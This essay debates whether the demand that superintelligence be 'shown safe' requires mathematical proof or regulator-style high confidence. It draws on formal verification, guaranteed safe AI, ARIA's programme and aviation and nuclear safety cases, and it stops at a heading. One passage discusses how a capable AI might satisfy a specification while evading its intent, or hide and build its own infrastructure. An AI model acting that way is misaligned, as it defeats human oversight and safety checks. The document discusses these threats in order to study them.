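# Mathematical proof or high confidence: what standard of safety is demanded of superintelligence?

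## The demand that superintelligence be shown safe, and the objection that this proves too much

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Several leading AI companies intend to build one. Many scientists, politicians and members of the public say that nobody should do so until someone has shown that it will be safe. Critics usually object that this demand proves too much, because nobody ever proved an airliner, a vaccine or a parliament safe, and almost everyone accepts all three. Much of the dispute is about what "shown safe" means. It could mean a mathematical proof that the system will do no catastrophic harm, or the kind of well-founded confidence that regulators require for aircraft and nuclear reactors.

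People also use the word "superintelligence" for very different things. The definition above follows the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose opening paragraph describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar set a much lower bar in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of a US bill from September 2026. They include any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, from the British campaign group ControlAI, defines superintelligence by power rather than cognitive skill. It includes any system that could seriously damage national security by neutralising or evading the government, the armed forces, the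 intelligence services or the police. The Trump administration now uses "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI in general. When Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that superintelligence was arriving, Common Dreams had to explain, in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, that he meant something far beyond the best human minds.

The dispute is only interesting for the strong definition of "superintelligence". If the term covered every chatbot, the demand would forbid software in everyday use, and critics would hardly need the examples of aircraft and vaccines to argue against it.

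### The Statement on Superintelligence

The clearest current form of the demand is the Statement, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, released on 22 October 2025. More than 800 public figures had signed by then, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). The total has since reached 71,390 signatories, including 5,000 who signed through the campaign group Ekō. Among them are the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice.

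The operative text is a single sentence of about thirty words. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence, not lifted before there is" agreement of two kinds:

1. Experts must have reached "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".
2. The project must also have "strong public buy-in".

The prohibition is therefore conditional, and the two conditions are independent. Scientists might agree that a system would be safe while the public still refused it, or the other way round. Only the scientific condition concerns safety, so only it raises the question of proof. It applies before anyone builds the system, and so takes effect earlier than a rule about selling a finished product. But the text does not use the word "proof" or give a figure for acceptable risk, and the institute does not name a body to decide when a consensus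 exists. The stated purpose was to make the breadth of opposition widely known.

The general idea has public support. In a US poll the institute published alongside the Statement, 64% of respondents agreed that superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The same two conditions reappeared in March 2026 in the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a set of principles from a coalition of public figures (The News International, 2026, *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration*). A draft Senate bill from the same month quotes the Statement in its findings (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026).

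Even OpenAI, which is building toward superintelligence, has adopted a position with a similar structure. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, according to Anews, in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). This would set a condition on each step rather than prohibit development, but the word "demonstrate" leaves the same uncertainty about how much evidence would be enough.

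Some campaigns go further than demanding that superintelligence be shown safe. The Sanders and Casar bill would prohibit it permanently, as the Los Angeles Times reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced ControlAI's bill in the UK Parliament in September 2026. That bill also bans such systems outright, with no clause that lifts the ban once someone has shown them to be safe. A permanent ban is open to other objections, but it sets no standard of evidence that a critic could apply to aircraft. The objection that the demand proves too much therefore applies only to people who would allow superintelligence once it is shown to be safe.

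### What it means to prove too much

A reader commenting on Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a blog post supporting the Statement, put the objection bluntly: "Did ANY technology EVER meet those criteria???" The reader listed fire, the printing press, the chemical industry, automobiles, television and cellphones, thinking mainly of public buy-in, since new technologies have often caused panic. The safety condition can be tested in the same way, by applying the reasoning behind it to something people already accept, called a comparator, and checking whether it would have forbidden that too.

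Logicians have described this form of argument since at least 1857, when J. W. Gilbart wrote of an argument that would "also prove other points that neither of the disputants admit to be true", a passage the philosopher Moti Mizrahi quotes in *On Proving Too Much*. The best-known case is Gaunilo's reply to Anselm. Anselm argued that God, as the greatest conceivable being, must exist, because existing is greater than not existing. Gaunilo replied that the same reasoning would also prove that a perfect island exists. Since there is no such island, something had to be wrong with Anselm's argument.

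A more everyday case comes from the readers' comments on Slate Star Codex's *Proving Too Much* (2013). A father tells his daughter that her boyfriend is a bad influence because he is a criminal. She answers that this proves too much, because Martin Luther King was also a criminal and would not have been a bad influence. If the father's reason was that all criminals are bad influences, she has refuted it.

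The commenters supplied two good answers for the father, though. He can point to a relevant difference between the cases, since King broke unjust laws to protest against them, while the boyfriend (let us suppose) robs liquor stores. Or he can say that he never meant that every criminal is a bad influence, only that criminals are much more likely than other people to be one, which a single exception does not refute. Either answer defeats the objection, but the first requires him to replace "because he is a criminal" with "because he robs liquor stores", so his daughter has at least made him state his reason properly.

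The same structure appears if one writes the demand out as an argument:

1. Nobody should build a technology until someone has shown it to be safe.
2. Nobody has shown superintelligence to be safe.
3. So nobody should build superintelligence yet.

The critic replaces "superintelligence" with "airliners" and reaches the absurd conclusion that nobody should build airliners yet. Mizrahi distinguishes three things that a charge of proving too much can mean: the argument has a valid form but a false premise, its premises give it only inconclusive support, or its form is invalid. The form here is valid, since the argument only applies a general rule to a case. So the objection is most naturally read as an attack on line 1, the general rule.

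Advocates can resist this objection in at least two ways. The version about airliners needs its own line 2, "nobody has shown airliners to be safe", and whether that is true depends on what "shown" means. Advocates can also deny that they hold line 1, since the critic, not the Statement, supplied the rule about technology in general. An advocate might hold only that nobody should build something that could end human civilisation until someone has shown it to be safe, which would not cover airliners. That position needs its own argument, because critics can fairly ask whether the difference justifies a stricter standard of evidence, and how much stricter.

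This objection has limits even when it succeeds. As another commenter on the Slate Star Codex post observed, it shows that an argument contains a flaw without locating it. It also doesn't show that the conclusion is false. If the argument above fails, there may still be other good reasons not to build superintelligence. The other side must also accept the thing used for comparison. Someone who sincerely believed that nobody should have built airliners could consistently accept that the argument forbids them. Finally, the objection is most secure against strict deductions. The essay *arguments that arguments prove too much often prove too much* cautions that it does not automatically carry over to reasoning that is only approximately deductive, which the father ends up using when he talks about likelihoods.

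### Two readings of "shown safe"

The words people use to demand safety, such as "prove", "guarantee" and "show", do not settle how much evidence they want. A mathematician proves a theorem by deriving it from axioms, which leaves no room for exceptions, but a prosecutor can prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and still leave some room for error. A mathematical guarantee holds in every case that its assumptions cover, while the guarantee on a washing machine allows for the possibility that the machine will break. "Show" can refer to a geometric proof that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, or to crash tests that demonstrate that a car protects its passengers.

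"Consensus" is less obvious, because it describes how many experts agree without specifying what they agree about. Scientists could reach a broad consensus that a catastrophe is impossible, or that its probability is below some small figure. The Statement's phrase "will be done safely" fits either conclusion. Read strictly, "will" excludes every failure, but people ordinarily say that a flight will arrive safely without claiming to have ruled out a crash.

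This looseness has already affected the debate. The policy writer Dean Ball objected to what he called the "until proven safe" part of the Statement, although the word "proven" does not occur in it. In the institute's own press release, one signatory hopes for systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people" and another asks for "adequate safety measures". ControlAI's bill is less ambiguous. It would require the British government to explain why its precautions against dangerous AI capabilities give "a reasonable degree of assurance", which is clearly not a demand for mathematical proof. However, the phrase applies to rules for keeping developers away from superintelligence, not to a superintelligence that someone wants permission to build.

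Two definitions make the difference explicit.

Under the proof standard, showing that a superintelligence is safe means proving mathematically, or being completely certain, that it will do no catastrophic harm. A system with any remaining chance of catastrophe, however small, does not meet the standard.

Under the high-confidence standard, "shown safe" means that there is well-supported confidence that the risk is below a stated level. This confidence must be calibrated, meaning that the estimated probabilities match how often such events occur. A developer can meet this standard while admitting that a catastrophe remains possible.

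Under the proof standard, "this aircraft has been proved safe" means that someone has established with certainty that the aircraft will never suffer a catastrophic accident, whatever the weather and whatever the maintenance crew or pilots do. No aircraft has ever been proved safe in this sense. Under the high-confidence standard, the same sentence means that engineers have enough evidence to justify believing that the risk of such an accident is below an agreed level. Regulators make this kind of judgement whenever they approve an airliner for passengers, and the judgement can be correct even if one of the aircraft later crashes.

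So a critic who says "no aircraft has ever been proved safe" and an advocate who answers "of course aircraft have been proved safe" may agree on all the facts. But their dispute need not be entirely about words. A critic could accept the weaker reading and still argue that it forbids too much. The first people to build aeroplanes had no record of safe flights, and engineers learned much of what they now know about safe flight by flying. An advocate might insist on the stronger reading because extinction is at stake.

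That leaves open which standard the demand's advocates and critics each have in mind, going by their own words, and whether the objection still works against the advocates if they mean only high confidence.

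## What a mathematical proof about an AI system would establish

Computer scientists in the field of formal verification already prove theorems about programs and machines, and their experience shows fairly precisely what the proof standard would require of a superintelligence. Their theorems are always about a mathematical description of a machine, so how much they establish about the real machine depends on how accurate the description is.

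### The four parts of a safety proof

A formal safety proof has four parts:

1. A model of the system, which describes mathematically what it does in each situation.
2. A model of its surroundings, which describes what situations can arise and how the world responds.
3. A specification, the formal statement of what the system must or must not do.
4. A theorem that the modelled system meets the specification, as long as the surroundings behave as modelled.

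Suppose an AI controller fills a rooftop water tank. The tank holds 1,000 litres, and the engineers want to prove that it will never overflow. Once a minute, the controller reads the water level, x, in litres. It adds 100 litres if x is 900 or less, and nothing if x is higher. This rule is the model of the system.

In the engineers' model of the surroundings, the tank starts with at most 1,000 litres, the residents draw off some amount d each minute, and water enters only through the controller's valve. If the controller lets in u litres, the level goes from x to x + u − d. The specification is that x never exceeds 1,000.

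The proof has two cases. If the level is 900 or less at the start of a minute, it can rise by at most 100, so it ends the minute at 1,000 or below. If the level is above 900, the controller adds nothing, so the level cannot rise. The tank starts within the limit and no minute can take it over, so it never overflows. The proof covers every possible pattern of water use over any length of time, which no amount of testing could do.

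The engineers could replace this rule with a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from numbers set during training. They would then need to prove that the network never sets u above 1,000 − x, the room left in the tank. Software can check this for a small network with a single input. The equivalent fact about a large AI system would be far harder to prove, or even to state, but the proof would have the same four parts.

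### Where certainty leaks out

The theorem about the tank is certain, but the top-floor flat could still flood. Rain might get in through a broken lid, or the sensor might stick at 850 litres while the water keeps rising. The engineers left both possibilities out of their model, so the theorem does not cover them.

Computers have the same problem at the level of electronics. Suppose someone proves, from the circuit diagram and the theoretical behaviour of transistors, that a program cannot change memory cell 2. In an attack called rowhammer, the program rapidly changes cells 1 and 3 on either side, and the electromagnetic disturbance alters cell 2 without the program ever writing to it. The proof is valid, but real transistors do not behave exactly like the ideal ones it describes. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* gives this example on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website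 of a book about superintelligence.

The gap can also lie in other software. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes describes testing a version of the compression library zlib that had a proof of correctness in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Running it on many generated inputs exposed a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for it. The error was in the Lean runtime, the software that runs Lean programs, and the proof did not cover the runtime.

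Specifications can be incomplete too. A controller that never opens the valve would satisfy the engineers' specification, but the residents would have no water. A famous case from cryptography appears in *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could break his encryption system could also factor a very large number into primes. Cryptographers called such systems "provably secure". Ron Rivest soon pointed out that the system was much easier to break if an attacker could trick the user into decrypting a message the attacker had chosen. Rabin's theorem was still true, but its security requirements did not cover this kind of attack.

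Other attackers have used information that the designers never thought of as part of the system. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher broke an early version of RSA, another encryption system, by studying the error messages it returned after failed attacks. Attackers can also sometimes work out the secret by measuring the electricity a computer uses while it decrypts.

Rabin's proof also rests on an unproved assumption. He showed that an efficient way of breaking the system would give an efficient way of factoring large numbers, which is reassuring only if factoring is hard. Mathematicians have good reason to think it is, because they have long searched for a fast method without finding one, but that reason comes from experience, like an engineer's reasons for trusting a type of steel.

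Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. In 2007 Alexandra Boldyreva and colleagues published a digital signature scheme called OMS, with a proof that it was secure. Two years later another team showed that it was easy to break. The proof of one theorem was only four pages long, but it contained an error that nobody had noticed, as MIRI recounts.

Computers have come close to eliminating errors of this last kind. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it does not matter if an AI writes nonsense in a proof, because a small, separately verified checking program will reject any invalid step. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, observed in 2005 that if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. Checking programs can have bugs, and Lean has had some. But programmers have written versions of its core in several languages, and a bug in one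 version is unlikely to be in another, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

The other gaps are harder to close with a proof checker. It can confirm that the theorem follows from the model and assumptions people gave it, but not that these match the real system, for example that the tank has a lid.

### What people have proved so far

Until recently, the main obstacle to formal verification was the labor it required. The classic achievement is the proof that seL4, a small operating system kernel, meets its specification, which took 20 person-years. A kernel is the core program that controls what all the other programs on a computer can do. The effort seems to have been worthwhile, since Nora Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* that seL4 and other verified components held up when teams of testers made sustained attempts to break into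 real systems that used them, including a helicopter.

AI has greatly reduced the work needed to prove properties of software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described how the company and its partner Theorem had used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026).

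Claude started from "fuzz tests" that programmers had already written for these libraries, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. It turned the tests into formal specifications and proved them, which established that no input up to a certain size causes a crash, rather than only that none of the inputs tried did. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points into the libraries and that a typical proof is about 600,000 lines long. A separate program called Rocq checked the proofs. Claude also found bugs that years of testing had missed. One of them, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, so random testing was unlikely to find it.

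Each guarantee covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions written into its proof. The programs all ran one task at a time, on a RISC-V processor, in a mathematical model of the Linux operating system. A library that passed is free of certain kinds of crash under those conditions, but it might still return wrong answers or be useful to a criminal.

The following month, AI produced a much more famous proof. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Alpöge had found it with Claude, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean. No human could read that much, but within a day Lean's users certified it as correct. They describe four checks in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026):

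1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is the right one.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement.
4. Several independent checking programs accept the proof.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that all 175,187 modules of the proof compiled and that its main theorems depended on only three standard axioms. The result is about as certain as anyone can be, and it shows that a proof can now be within reach even when it is difficult and long.

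### Why cheaper proofs do not define harm

The first of those four checks was easy for the Riemann hypothesis. The formal statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had carefully reviewed it. The hypothesis is also short, and mathematicians agree about what it means, whereas nobody has a comparable formal statement of "this system harms no one".

AI can help write specifications, but it does much better when someone supplies them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws in macOS, Linux and Rust* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 on 21 known logic bugs, errors in which a program breaks a rule its designers meant it to follow. When the model wrote informal proofs of correctness, it found 8 of the bugs if it had to infer the rule from the source code and all 21 if researchers told it the rule.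 When it reviewed the code as an agent instead, it found 11 without the rule and 20 with it.

Models are getting better at inferring what programmers want. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 1 bug using the review method without being told the rules, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. But the researchers could grade these attempts only because developers had already fixed every bug, and the fixes showed what the programs were supposed to do. A definition of harm can't be graded this way because there is no equivalent set of corrections to check it against.

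Proofs about software usually concern the program itself, for example that it never writes outside its own memory. A proof of harmlessness would also have to cover everything the program could affect. For example, a series of ordinary requests to a distant database might happen to trigger an unknown bug. To prove that this will never happen, engineers would need a model of every machine the program might contact, including its undiscovered bugs. If the program deals with people, they would need a model of those people too.

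Even a perfect model of the world would not settle what counts as harm. An AI that helps one bakery win customers harms the bakery across the street, but most people would not want a specification that forbids this. If engineers counted every disadvantage to anyone as harm, the only system sure to pass would be one that did nothing. So somebody has to decide which harms count and how much risk of them is acceptable. In Ammann's view, how the people affected can deliberate over these choices is an open problem, partly for social scientists.

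The proof standard concerns only catastrophic harm, which leaves less to argue about because almost everyone agrees that human extinction would be catastrophic. But the engineers would still have to express "causes human extinction" in terms of whatever their model contains, such as the messages a system sends or the code it writes. A list of forbidden outputs would not be enough, because a message that leads to catastrophe after a hundred further steps may look harmless. Ammann, in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, says that getting the specification and assumptions right "remains genuinely hard" even for ordinary software. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, says that new companies using AI to verify software still need someone to write the specifications first, and that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use a program.

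### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by the software engineer David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes proving something weaker. In its approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the AI meets the specification within the world model.

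These are the same parts as in the tank example, but the specification can be a statement about probability. Ammann's example is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. For the tank, the engineers could add rain and sensor faults to the model, with a probability for each, and then prove that the chance of an overflow in any year is below one in a million.

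The proof does not have to describe how the AI works. The engineers could add a second valve that shuts whenever the level passes 900 litres, whatever the controller does. If the inlet pipe can deliver at most 100 litres a minute, they can prove, without knowing anything about the controller, that the tank will not overflow. Ammann describes more elaborate such systems, which combine a main controller with a monitor and a backup controller that takes over when necessary. Such designs let engineers use an AI that nobody understands or trusts, but only if it has no effects except through the valve.

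The value of a guarantee like this depends on how accurate the world model is. If the proof limits the probability of harm to ε, and the probability that the world model is wrong in some way that matters is δ, then the overall probability of harm is at most ε + δ. If ε is one in a million and δ is one in a hundred, the engineers can conclude only that the risk is below about one in a hundred. Reducing ε to one in a billion would barely lower that bound.

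Researchers can build some of this doubt into the model. Ammann wants models that can represent both ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty that nobody can put a definite number on. An engineer who does not know how often the sensor sticks could give a range of rates, and the proof would have to hold for the worst one. But no model can include every way it might be wrong, so some δ always remains. Researchers have to use testing, experience and expert judgement to show that it is small.

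A successful guaranteed safe AI would therefore meet the high-confidence standard rather than the proof standard, even though the best evidence for its safety might be a mathematical proof.

### Dickson's criticisms and Omohundro's replies

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argued that researchers were promising far more than formal verification could deliver. He mainly criticized the idea of proving things about the physical world. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, replied in the comments. He had co-written the guaranteed safe AI paper and, together with the physicist Max Tegmark, had earlier argued that proof is the only path to controllable AI.

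Dickson's best example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck to guarantee that bugs in the landing software would not cause a failure. They proved nothing about the landing itself, or about what would happen if a transistor failed. About half of all Mars missions have failed. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software, so even perfect verification would leave about 80% of the risk.

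Omohundro replied that engineers do have reliable models of the physical world. People cross about 5 million bridges every day, and bridges rarely collapse, because engineers have precise rules for building them and know when the rules apply. An AI could design a bridge and supply a proof in Lean that the design follows the rules, and anyone could check the proof without trusting the AI or an expert.

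Another commenter answered that these rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to fall could look for a design that obeyed every rule and collapsed anyway. I think this is the most serious objection in the case of superintelligence.

A capable AI trying to get around a specification would search for the cases the specification's writers had missed. Omohundro agreed that present engineering practice would not withstand such an adversary, but he concluded that only a proof covering every attack available to a given class of adversaries would be enough.

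Dickson also argued that the most worrying threats are too complicated to model. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, he wrote, researchers would need to simulate its effects on a human body. In 2022 one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes of a single, unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Collecting the starting data would be just as difficult. Google scientists' map of about one-millionth of a human brain filled 1.4 petabytes.

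These figures count against a more ambitious proposal than the one Omohundro was defending. He said that he and Tegmark mainly wanted to use proofs for "much more mundane things", such as software without security holes and hardware that does not leak secrets. A commenter on Dickson's essay made the same complaint about the DNA example. Proving that a synthesis machine will not make certain listed pathogens does not require simulating the human body, but the proof would give no protection against a pathogen missing from the list.

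Dickson and Omohundro were closer on probability than they first appear. Dickson took the advocates to be promising failure rates of zero, and said that rough estimates of failure rates would be a much more reasonable aim. Yet he also quoted Dalrymple and colleagues as wanting to keep the risk below "a conservatively specified bound", which need not be zero. Omohundro likewise accepted that nobody can prevent every physical failure, and aimed to limit the probability of failures and the damage they do. The remaining dispute is whether a limit derived from a model deserves to be called a guarantee, which depends on the size of δ.

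Events since 2024 have settled part of the argument. Dickson expected major help from AI to come only with superintelligence, if at all, which would be too late. Omohundro cited experts who thought AI would prove theorems as well as a human with a PhD by 2026, and the results on the 123 libraries and the Riemann hypothesis have exceeded that forecast. But Dickson had already conceded that AI would probably help with proving theorems. He thought the bottleneck was modelling the world and writing specifications, and neither result required a model of people or the physical world.

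His last criticism was that a proof about a machine is useful only if the machine being used is the one the proof describes. A buyer cannot easily tell whether the circuits match the design or contain a secret back door, and someone who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the machine at all. Omohundro hoped to solve this with tamper-resistant hardware and reliable records of where each component came from. Ammann lists this problem among those that still need work.

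When another commenter asked whether he thought anyone could prove that something like a human brain would always act safely, Omohundro said he was focused on protecting infrastructure from attacks by AI. The commenter pointed out that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure somewhere out of reach, and Omohundro agreed that AIs hiding themselves could be a huge problem. Verified infrastructure would be valuable because it would make a dangerous superintelligence less able to do harm, but it would fall far short of proving that the superintelligence is harmless. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, similarly argues that using AI to write verified software is a good idea but no substitute for work on AI safety.

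### What became of ARIA's programme

The largest attempt to put guaranteed safe AI into practice came from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research. Dalrymple (2023), in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, suggested that combining scientific world models with mathematical proofs might let people benefit from powerful AI without harm. ARIA then committed £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI, directed by Dalrymple.

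The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to help build a consensus that people should deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers", systems that check its actions against a specification.

Both aims changed within two years. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled a competition to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have the necessary abilities. ARIA redirected the £18 million set aside for this work to tools for writing and checking proofs. As a first demonstration, Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and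 air traffic control.

ARIA later dropped the next round of projects on physical systems as well, and moved its applied work towards cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme had relied on the hypothesis that developers might not make dangerous AI openly available, and the pace of progress had proved this wrong. Dalrymple became an adviser and Ammann took over as director. In her revised plan of May 2026, Ammann acknowledges that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and aims instead to make society more resilient to AI.

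By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. The programme will run until the end of 2027. ARIA said it changed course for reasons of speed and politics, and did not report that the mathematics had failed. But the change means ARIA will do less than it had planned to test the harder part of the original idea, which was to prove limits on the harm an AI could do in the physical world. The early projects on physical systems, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, will end on schedule, though ARIA has considered extending a few.

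## What high confidence means in aviation and nuclear power

Aviation and nuclear regulators apply the high-confidence standard to machines that could kill hundreds or thousands of people. The manufacturer or operator has to make a catastrophe very unlikely and give good reasons for believing that it is. Giving the reasons is often harder, because engineers could build a system that will never fail and still have no way of showing it.

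### Safety cases

The operator of a British nuclear site needs a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), and the licence requires it to produce a safety case. ONR's *Safety cases*, a guide for inspectors, defines this as "a structured argument, supported by evidence, to justify nuclear safety" at each stage of an installation's life.

ONR expects readers to be able to follow a trail from claims, through arguments, to evidence. One of its examples of a claim is that nuclear fuel keeps its radioactive products sealed in. A much simplified case for that claim, with an invented argument and figures, might look like this:

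1. Claim: the fuel stays sealed in normal operation and in every foreseeable fault.
2. Argument: the metal tubes around the fuel stay intact below 1,200°C, and the worst foreseeable fault would heat them only to 900°C.
3. Evidence: furnace tests on sample tubes, calculations of how hot the fuel would get in each fault, experiments that check the computer program behind those calculations, and inspections of used fuel from similar reactors.

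Laying the case out this way shows inspectors what it depends on. They might ask whether tubes that have spent years in a reactor can still withstand 1,200°C, or whether the engineers left a fault off the list. ONR also expects operators to point out weaknesses in their own case and to make cautious assumptions where they are unsure.

A safety case can still be worthless. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared its safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with more than 30 years of service must already be safe. ONR's guide has an appendix on their mistakes. A long safety case isn't necessarily a good one either. ONR rewrote its guidance in June 2026 to cut needless complexity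 and make safety cases "practical, operational documents" again, according to *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026).

Aircraft manufacturers make similar arguments about each system on an airliner, and some AI developers have begun to write safety cases too.

### How safe an airliner or a reactor has to be

American airliners have to satisfy the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular with the number AC 25.1309-1B, is its guidance on how manufacturers can show that an aircraft's systems are safe enough. They first work out how bad the effects of each possible failure would be. The worse the effects, the lower the probability the FAA will accept:

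| Severity | Typical effects | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency uses matching categories and figures. Failure data are rarely precise, so the FAA may accept an estimate up to about three times the limit in the two worst categories.

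The figure of one in a billion goes back to Concorde, the supersonic airliner. In the 1960s British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in every million flight hours, and that faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. They therefore wanted systems to cause fewer than one such accident in 10 million hours. Adding up the probability of every failure was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided the limit equally among them. Each type of failure could then happen no more than once in a billion flight hours.

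The limit therefore applies to each kind of failure, not to the whole aircraft. Suppose airlines fly 1,000 aircraft of one model for 3,000 hours a year each, over 30 years. In those 90 million hours, a kind of failure exactly at the limit has about a 9% chance of happening even once. If the model had 100 such kinds of failure, the airlines could expect about nine catastrophes. The FAA stresses that its figures are not targets for the accident rate. It has kept them since Concorde because aircraft certified this way have turned out to be acceptably safe.

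*Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) describes how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets goals for limiting the risk to people who live near a nuclear plant. Accidents at the plant should add no more than 0.1% to the other risks of prompt death that Americans face, and the plant's operation should add no more than 0.1% to cancer deaths in the area.

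Estimating deaths requires a long chain of calculations, so the NRC usually works with two simpler measures. Core damage frequency is how often the fuel would overheat so badly that its radioactive material could harm the public if it escaped. Large early release frequency is how often a lot of that material would escape before the emergency services could protect people nearby. NRC staff use both to decide whether an operator may make changes to a plant. Their usual benchmarks are one core damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year is one reactor-year) and one large early release in 100,000. If all of the world's 400 or so power reactors only just met the first benchmark, there would be a core damage accident about every 25 years.

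In its original policy on safety goals, the commission proposed studying a stricter limit of one large release per million reactor-years (NRC, 1998). Its staff later advised against this limit because it would have been stricter than the safety goals themselves.

ONR states its limits in terms of deaths and radiation doses. Its draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) limits the risk that accidents kill any particular person to 1 in 10,000 a year, and the risk that they kill 100 or more people to 1 in 100,000 a year. The closest equivalent to a large release is an accident that gives someone outside the site more than 1,000 millisieverts, enough to cause radiation sickness. The limit for all such accidents at a facility combined is 1 in 10,000 a year. ONR considers any risk above these limits unacceptable. Once the risk is 100 times lower than the limit, its inspectors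 stop pressing for improvements. Between those two levels, the operator has to keep reducing the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

In the draft, ONR (2026) renamed these figures from targets to "risk indicators" to clarify what they are for. The final version is due in December 2026 (ONR, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026). The AI researcher Stuart Russell and others have applied nuclear figures to superintelligence.

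### How sure the regulator has to be

All these figures are levels of risk, which are separate from how confident anyone should be that a machine meets them. Suppose a company knows from 50 years of use that its valves fail once in a million hours, and a rival claims the same rate for a new design based on a calculation that nobody has checked. Both claim the same level of risk, but the first has much better grounds.

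ONR's draft says operators should show that any sequence of events leading to a large or early release is either physically impossible or "extremely unlikely, with a high degree of confidence". Showing that it is physically impossible is close to meeting the proof standard. The second option is the high-confidence standard, with "extremely unlikely" as the level of risk.

When the permitted failure rate is very low, even a small chance that the calculation is wrong matters a great deal, as it did for guaranteed safe AI. If engineers calculate a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, but there is a 1% chance that the true rate is one in 100,000, they should put the risk at about one in 10 million per hour, which is 100 times the limit of one in a billion.

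Regulators know this, and they do not accept a low calculated failure rate by itself. The FAA will reject a system whose calculated failure rate is below one in a billion if experience shows that the failure can happen. In a study of five American reactors, the NRC advised readers to treat calculated core damage frequencies below 1 in 100,000 a year "with caution", because the analysts might have left something out.

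### What testing can show

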